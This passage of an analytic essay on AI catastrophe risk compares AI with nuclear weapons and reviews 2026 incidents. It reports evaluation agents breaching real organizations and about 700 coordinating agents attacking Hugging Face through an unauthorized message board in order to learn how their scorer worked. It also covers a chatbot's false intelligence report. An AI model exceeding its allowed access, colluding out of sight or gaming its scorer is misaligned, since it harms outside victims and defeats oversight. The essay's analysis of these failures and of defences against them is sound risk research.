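This route is probably easier to block. People can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. They also leave messages and payment records that investigators can find, whereas a misaligned AI might hide its reasoning. One person can direct only a limited number of systems. Above all, the people inside the organization want to live and would normally stop once they saw the damage, unlike the paperclip machine. Extinction by this route is therefore hard to imagine unless the harm is sudden or irreversible.

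*TASRA* has a separate category for AI harms that no single institution is mainly responsible for. In these cases, the staff of each company may see only a small, harmless-looking part of what is happening.

Catastrophe does not require machine agency, as was already clear from nuclear weapons. Capability alone is not enough to cause it, because how people use a capability matters as much as when it arrives. The argument is most persuasive about timing, since rules that apply only to systems with their own plans might come into force too late.

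### Where the comparison with nuclear technology breaks down

People usually draw lessons about this kind of danger from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and collects the differences between nuclear weapons and AI noted in those works and by their critics. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects that governments controlled from the start. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Hiroshima also left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, while people still disagree about the dangers of AI.

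Some researchers would treat advanced computer chips like uranium, since both are physical and come from few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also has no nuclear parallel. Anyone with a copy can run the model, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without scarce material.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has other limits. Cold War locks and two-person rules never had to work against the weapon itself, but an AI system's safeguards might have to withstand the system's own attempts to get around them. Warheads also spend nearly all their time in storage, while people use AI models constantly. This use exposes the public to far more errors, but it also lets engineers learn from small ones, which they could never do with nuclear war. A flaw in a model is present in every copy.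 However, a company can withdraw or repair a model that it runs on its own computers, while nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could calculate a safety factor by comparing the heat a fireball gained with the heat it lost. AI developers cannot yet calculate one because nobody has an equally reliable theory of what a trained AI system will do.

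Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for thinking about rivalry. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed this plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Still, governments once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international body, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to take seriously. One awkward lesson comes from a model of technology races that Hatz describes, which suggests that investment in safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

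Nuclear power may be a better guide than nuclear weapons to the risks of AI that malfunctions. Nuclear regulators expect operators to show that a plant is safe before they run it, and to report incidents so that others can learn from them. Hatz cites a proposal that AI developers should decide in advance which events they have to report. If a rule like that had been properly enforced, the operators at Three Mile Island might have learned about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. It would help less with an AI system that hides its failures, because developers can only report the failures they notice.

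## AI accidents and near misses in 2026

Two kinds of AI accident became public in 2026. In the spring, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel. From April to July, AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into the computers of real organizations. None of these accidents came near the scale of a catastrophe, but there is little other experience of how serious AI accidents unfold, so they matter for much the same reason as the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

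### The report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described the ship episode for CNN on 18 September. It took place during the American war with Iran, which had started over Washington's vow to keep nuclear weapons out of Iranian hands. Two detailed retellings, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, give this sequence:

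1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
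3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the form of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. Officers treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off.

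The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN's account is based on four unnamed sources. The many later articles rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm the account, and they disagree about what the four sources said. Ynetnews reports that all four said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes this to only two, as does Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine report that traces the claims to their sources more carefully. The lower number is probably right. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the planned boarding as an attack on the ship, which is more than the sources described.

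A single source said the incident "almost started a war" and called the report "entirely false". The source may have known the operation well, but whether China would have fought over a boarded cargo ship is a matter of judgement, and Perfil points out that there is too little public evidence to check it. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but would have led to a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances.

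The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to AFP, which published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), written in October, contains no official statement either. The ship's name and the exact date remain secret. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Outsiders therefore have only the sources' word for the central claim that the report was wrong.

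### How a wrong answer became intelligence

Chatbots sometimes state false things fluently and with apparent confidence, an error known as hallucination. The analyst at least knew that the answer came from a chatbot, but the officers who received the report seem to have learned this only at the end.

*Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip.pl, calls the process "authority laundering". A person who reads an answer in a chat window has some reason to doubt it, but the next reader sees a standard document that an analyst has handled and that arrived by the usual route. The second use of AI, which only changed the format, may therefore have done as much damage as the first.

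The false alarm of June 1980 had a similar flaw, because NORAD's test messages had the same format as real warnings, but officers could check the satellites and radars within minutes. In the ship case, the way to check was to go back to the original data. Perfil reports that reviewers who did so found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. Anyone who had done the same before the aircraft took off could have found them.

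The chatbot's use of both public and secret intelligence may also have made the report look stronger than it was. Satellite and radar readings can be checked against each other, but here a single program both selected the public and secret material and interpreted it as a whole. A reader could easily mistake the result for agreement between two independent sources.

The reliability of such a finding depends on why the analyst checked the ship. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot recognizes 90 percent of cargoes that contain nuclear components and wrongly flags one harmless cargo in a thousand. If analysts run it on 100,000 ships and only one carries such components, they will get about 100 false alarms and probably one true one, so more than 99 percent of the alarms will be false. If they check only ships already suspected on other evidence, and one in a hundred of these carries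 components, about 90 percent of the alarms will be true. An officer who sees only the finished report cannot tell which kind of search produced it, and the chatbot's alarms become much less reliable when analysts start using it for routine searches.

Several of CNN's sources described conditions that make such errors likely. Veteran intelligence officials said that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may trust it too readily. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, and no single set of rules covers how to verify their output. The government's internal tools are not necessarily more reliable than commercial ones. A former senior official told CNN that they are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

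Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been adopting AI quickly. Hindustan Times reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give about three million soldiers and civilian employees access to leading AI models at every classification level. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The review that stopped the boarding was also a bureaucratic procedure, and a faster organization might have skipped it, though some of the barriers Hegseth wants to remove may be useless.

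Chip.pl observes that people were in control at every stage. One person asked the question and sent the report, others prepared the operation, and others stopped it. Human control formally worked as a safeguard, but so late that the earlier checks inspire little confidence. The slow pace of events probably helped. Forces can follow a cargo ship for days, so the system was loosely coupled in Perrow's sense and people had time to reconsider, which they would not have after a warning of incoming missiles.

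One source told CNN that the episode was not an isolated case, and The Maritime Executive also reports that similar errors had happened before. If so, the military had earlier chances to learn from them. The public learned about the ship months later and only through anonymous sources, and an analyst in another command who uses a different chatbot may never have heard about it. This secrecy recalls Sagan's finding that military organizations have reasons to keep quiet about their near misses.

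### Could such a mistake lead to nuclear war?

Slovic and Lin argue that AI could start a nuclear war without evil intent. In their scenario, a human leader makes the final decision and gives a disastrous order because an AI system has reinforced a mistaken belief, hurried the decision or supplied too much information.

The ship episode supports the basic claim, because armed forces moved on a false belief that came from a chatbot, while people gave all the orders. It supports the details less well. The officers had one clear, alarming report that was wrong, and they do not seem to have been overloaded with information. The error also concerned a boarding, and CNN's sources did not describe anyone considering nuclear weapons.

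In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) goes much further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. This claim skips several steps. American forces would have had to board, Chinese forces would have had to respond with violence, and both governments would have had to continue, despite strong reasons to stop, until one used nuclear weapons. Schelling insisted that an accident leads to war only through someone's decision, and this war would have required many decisions. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, according to Vermeer's team at RAND.

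A small chance of war per incident can add up if incidents are frequent. Suppose a mistaken boarding has a 5 percent chance of causing a deadly clash, one such clash in 20 becomes a war, and one such war in 10 becomes nuclear. A single boarding then has a 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 4,000, chance of leading to nuclear war. If AI errors led to 100 such boardings a year, the yearly risk would be about 2.5 percent. A review that stopped nine in ten of them would cut the risk to about 0.25 percent. These figures are invented, and 100 boardings a year is surely far too many at present, but they show why the frequency of such errors matters more than how close this one came to war. The military has not published that frequency.

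According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because the command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI models became part of the nuclear "decision chain" or gained unauthorized access to it. The ship episode suggests that the decision chain includes steps outside the command systems. A chatbot with no connection to any weapon can still supply the claim that starts a crisis, and safeguards on the launch system would not catch a problem with that claim.

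Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had advanced AI models make leaders' decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Earlier scholars had mostly theorized about how such systems would reason, or asked people how they would react to such systems. James Johnson, for example, argued that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signals rivals use to show restraint. Payne had written in 2021 that AI lacks the bodily and emotional basis of human strategic judgement, "for better and for worse". Fear helped some leaders hold back in 1962, but it can also push a government to strike first.

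Payne's study found sophisticated reasoning, which is a different quality from the one that failed in the ship case. A model may reason well about an opponent's intentions and still choose badly if someone gives it a false cargo list. In a simulation, the model is also given its facts, while in a real crisis much of the danger is that the facts may be false. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing beyond escalation to proliferation and arms control, but a test of choices does not by itself show how often a model invents the evidence for them.

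### AI agents that attacked real organizations

The summer's incidents began in cyber evaluations, which are tests of hacking ability that AI companies run to learn how dangerous a model might be before they release it. The agent tries to break into computers that the testers have set up for the purpose. These computers should not be connected to anyone else's.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that the company used internally. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and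 paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It reported a fourth incident in September, involving an early version of Claude.

The attack by OpenAI's agents was larger. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This closely fits Wiener's warning that operators may understand what a fast machine did only after it has finished.

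METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored their results worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive.

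Something must have connected the behaviour of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and the message board is an obvious candidate. If each of the 1,200 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that at least one joined would be about 70 percent, which is reason enough for a tester to worry about large numbers of agents. But on average only one or two would join, far fewer than the 700 that did.

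This also means that the 700 agents did not each decide separately to attack. If one agent proposed a plan and others adopted it, a single bad idea may have spread through the group. The failure would then have fewer origins than the number suggests, but it would be harder to contain, because each agent that adopts a mistake can pass it on to others.

### Did the models take live systems for an exercise?

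In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an exercise as if it were a real attack. A misconfigured evaluation can cause the opposite mistake. If it gives an AI agent access to real computers, the agent may attack them, believing they are part of the test.

Anthropic's incidents could have happened in this way. The testers had asked the models to carry out break-ins, and a configuration error gave the models access to organizations that should have been out of reach. That error alone does not show whether the models knew their targets were real. A model might have mistaken a company's network for a practice one, or noticed that it was real and continued because the task seemed to require it. The damage to the company would be the same in both cases, but the second would be a much stronger reason to distrust the model.

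The mistake fits the Hugging Face attack less well. If METR is right about the agents' motive, they attacked an outside company to learn how the scorer worked, so they presumably understood that they were being tested. They may have been confused about where the test ended, but what they did was closer to cheating on a test than to causing real damage by accident during one.

NORAD's remedy of a separate test site still applies to the innocent version of the error. AI companies can run hacking tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet. NORAD's officers could also check satellite and radar data to see whether the missiles were real. An agent inside a test may have no independent way to check whether a target is real, and after thousands of practice targets it has some reason to assume that the next one is practice too.

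### Engineering failures or early signs of wrong goals?

Biddle compares the companies' tests to a disastrous demonstration of a guided missile, in which people press the launch button and the missile veers off course. He disagrees with those who see the incidents as evidence that computers now have bad intentions. The companies' own employees have encouraged such fears. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and put the chance of human extinction by AI above 10 percent.

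Much of what happened was ordinary engineering failure. Testers misconfigured an evaluation, isolation failed, and agents trained to break into computers did so. These events can be explained without assuming that the machines had ambitions, as can the chip fault that turned zeros into twos.

The guided missile is still a poor comparison for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents coordinated over several days for a purpose that their developers had not given them. They set up a way to exchange messages with one another and tried to find out how their work was scored. This is misalignment in the ordinary technical sense. It resembles the case of the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points, except that the agents could look for the scoring rules as well as exploit them.

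The incident also doesn't look like the inconsistent failure that Hägele and colleagues expect to become typical. In their terms, hundreds of agents working together towards the same wrong end is much more a case of bias than of variance. One incident can't refute a forecast about what is typical, but it shows that consistent failures already occur outside toy problems.

"Bad intentions" is too strong a description, however. METR found agents curious about a scorer, and there is no sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or anyone else. The paperclip argument doesn't depend on malice either. It describes a system that treats the barriers people set up as obstacles to its aim, and the agents did something like this on a small scale. They did not show the long-term planning or the resistance to shutdown that the argument also assumes, and OpenAI was able to contain them once it learned what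 they were doing.

If the trouble was mainly poor isolation, better isolation should end it, because agents that can't get out will go back to their task. If instead the agents have learned to care more about their score than about the limits people set, they will keep looking for other gaps, and more capable agents will find more of them. Testers could study this in a sealed copy of a network by leaving one gap open, telling the agents plainly that it is out of bounds, and counting how many use it. Good behaviour would be only moderately reassuring, since an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

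Developers can act before this question is settled, because both readings call for stronger isolation and for monitoring that would detect an attack before the victim did. If the cause lies in the models' goals, companies also have to change how they train them, and stronger isolation will only delay the problem. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, which makes sense under either reading.

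### What the people and the systems intended

The same questions about intention that separate accidents from misuse can be put to each case.

| Case | What the developer wanted | What the operator wanted | What the system did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A useful assistant | Accurate intelligence, quickly | Gave a false answer, with no sign of any aim behind it | Malfunction that people trusted too much |
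| Anthropic's tests | A measurement of hacking ability | The same, since Anthropic was testing its own models | Carried out break-ins, but against real organizations | Failed containment, perhaps with a wrong goal |
| Hugging Face attack | A measurement of hacking ability | The same, since OpenAI was testing its own agents | Tried to learn how the scorer worked | Failed containment and misalignment |

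All three are accidents in the sense that no developer or operator wanted the harm. Other classifications would separate them. If the ship report had led to a war, Martin would classify it as misuse because people made the decisions, even though everyone involved was trying to do their job. He would classify a much larger version of the Hugging Face attack as an accident because the agents made the decisions themselves.

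Each case also has structural causes, which the table leaves out. The Pentagon is hurrying partly because it fears falling behind China. AI companies test dangerous abilities because they are building models that have them, in competition with one another. A more careful analyst or a correct configuration would have prevented the incident, but the pressure that made it likely would remain.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

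The best-known safeguard against an AI-caused nuclear war is Biden and Xi's promise, made in parallel statements in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American defence strategy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every decision to use such weapons or to stop using them. *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* analysis in which Erin Dumbacher cites both promises as protection against handing the decision to machines.

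These promises remain statements of policy, without inspections or penalties. Inspectors would struggle anyway, because from the outside a program that recommends a launch may look much like one that orders it. The promises are still useful because officers and officials in both countries can cite them as a public standard when somebody proposes a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin described.

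But the promise covers only the last step, and the ship episode went wrong near the first, even though humans controlled every decision about the ship. Dumbacher similarly worries that a deepfake, a convincing false video or recording, could persuade a leader that an enemy is about to strike, or that an intelligence system using AI could raise a false alarm about a mobilization. She wants people to keep control of early-warning systems too, until engineers can prevent hallucinations.

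That would help if the people can check what they see. An officer who oversees an AI warning system but sees only its output is in the same position as the officers who received the ship report. Petrov at least distrusted his new computer and could check its warnings against radar. Intelligence reports could allow a similar check by labeling any conclusion that AI produced and attaching the original data. These steps are not difficult, but they would slow the work somewhat, which is presumably why a military in a hurry has not made them universal.

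### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after CNN's story, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* used it to call for cooperation with the United States. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts including Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned that AI creates risks when speed takes precedence over verification. Shen is an academic and was not speaking for the Chinese government, though the newspaper is part of the Communist Party's press.

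The same week, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents, along with what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a statement a day later, China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. At the start of October, the channel had been agreed but had no record to judge it by.

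Suppose the agents in the Hugging Face attack had broken into a Chinese government network instead. For about a week, Chinese officials would have known that somebody in the United States was attacking them, while the American company responsible would not have known it was involved. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong might prevent retaliation, but China would have to decide whether to believe it, as with any reassurance over the nuclear hotline. Technical records that Chinese experts could examine would make the message more credible.

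The channel could not have helped as much with the ship. American officers had no reason to report an AI incident, because until shortly before the operation they thought they were acting on ordinary intelligence. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo through existing contacts, but they would have expected a denial whether or not the report was true, and the question would have warned the ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States could have used the channel to explain its mistake, but only after someone discovered that the mistake came from a chatbot.
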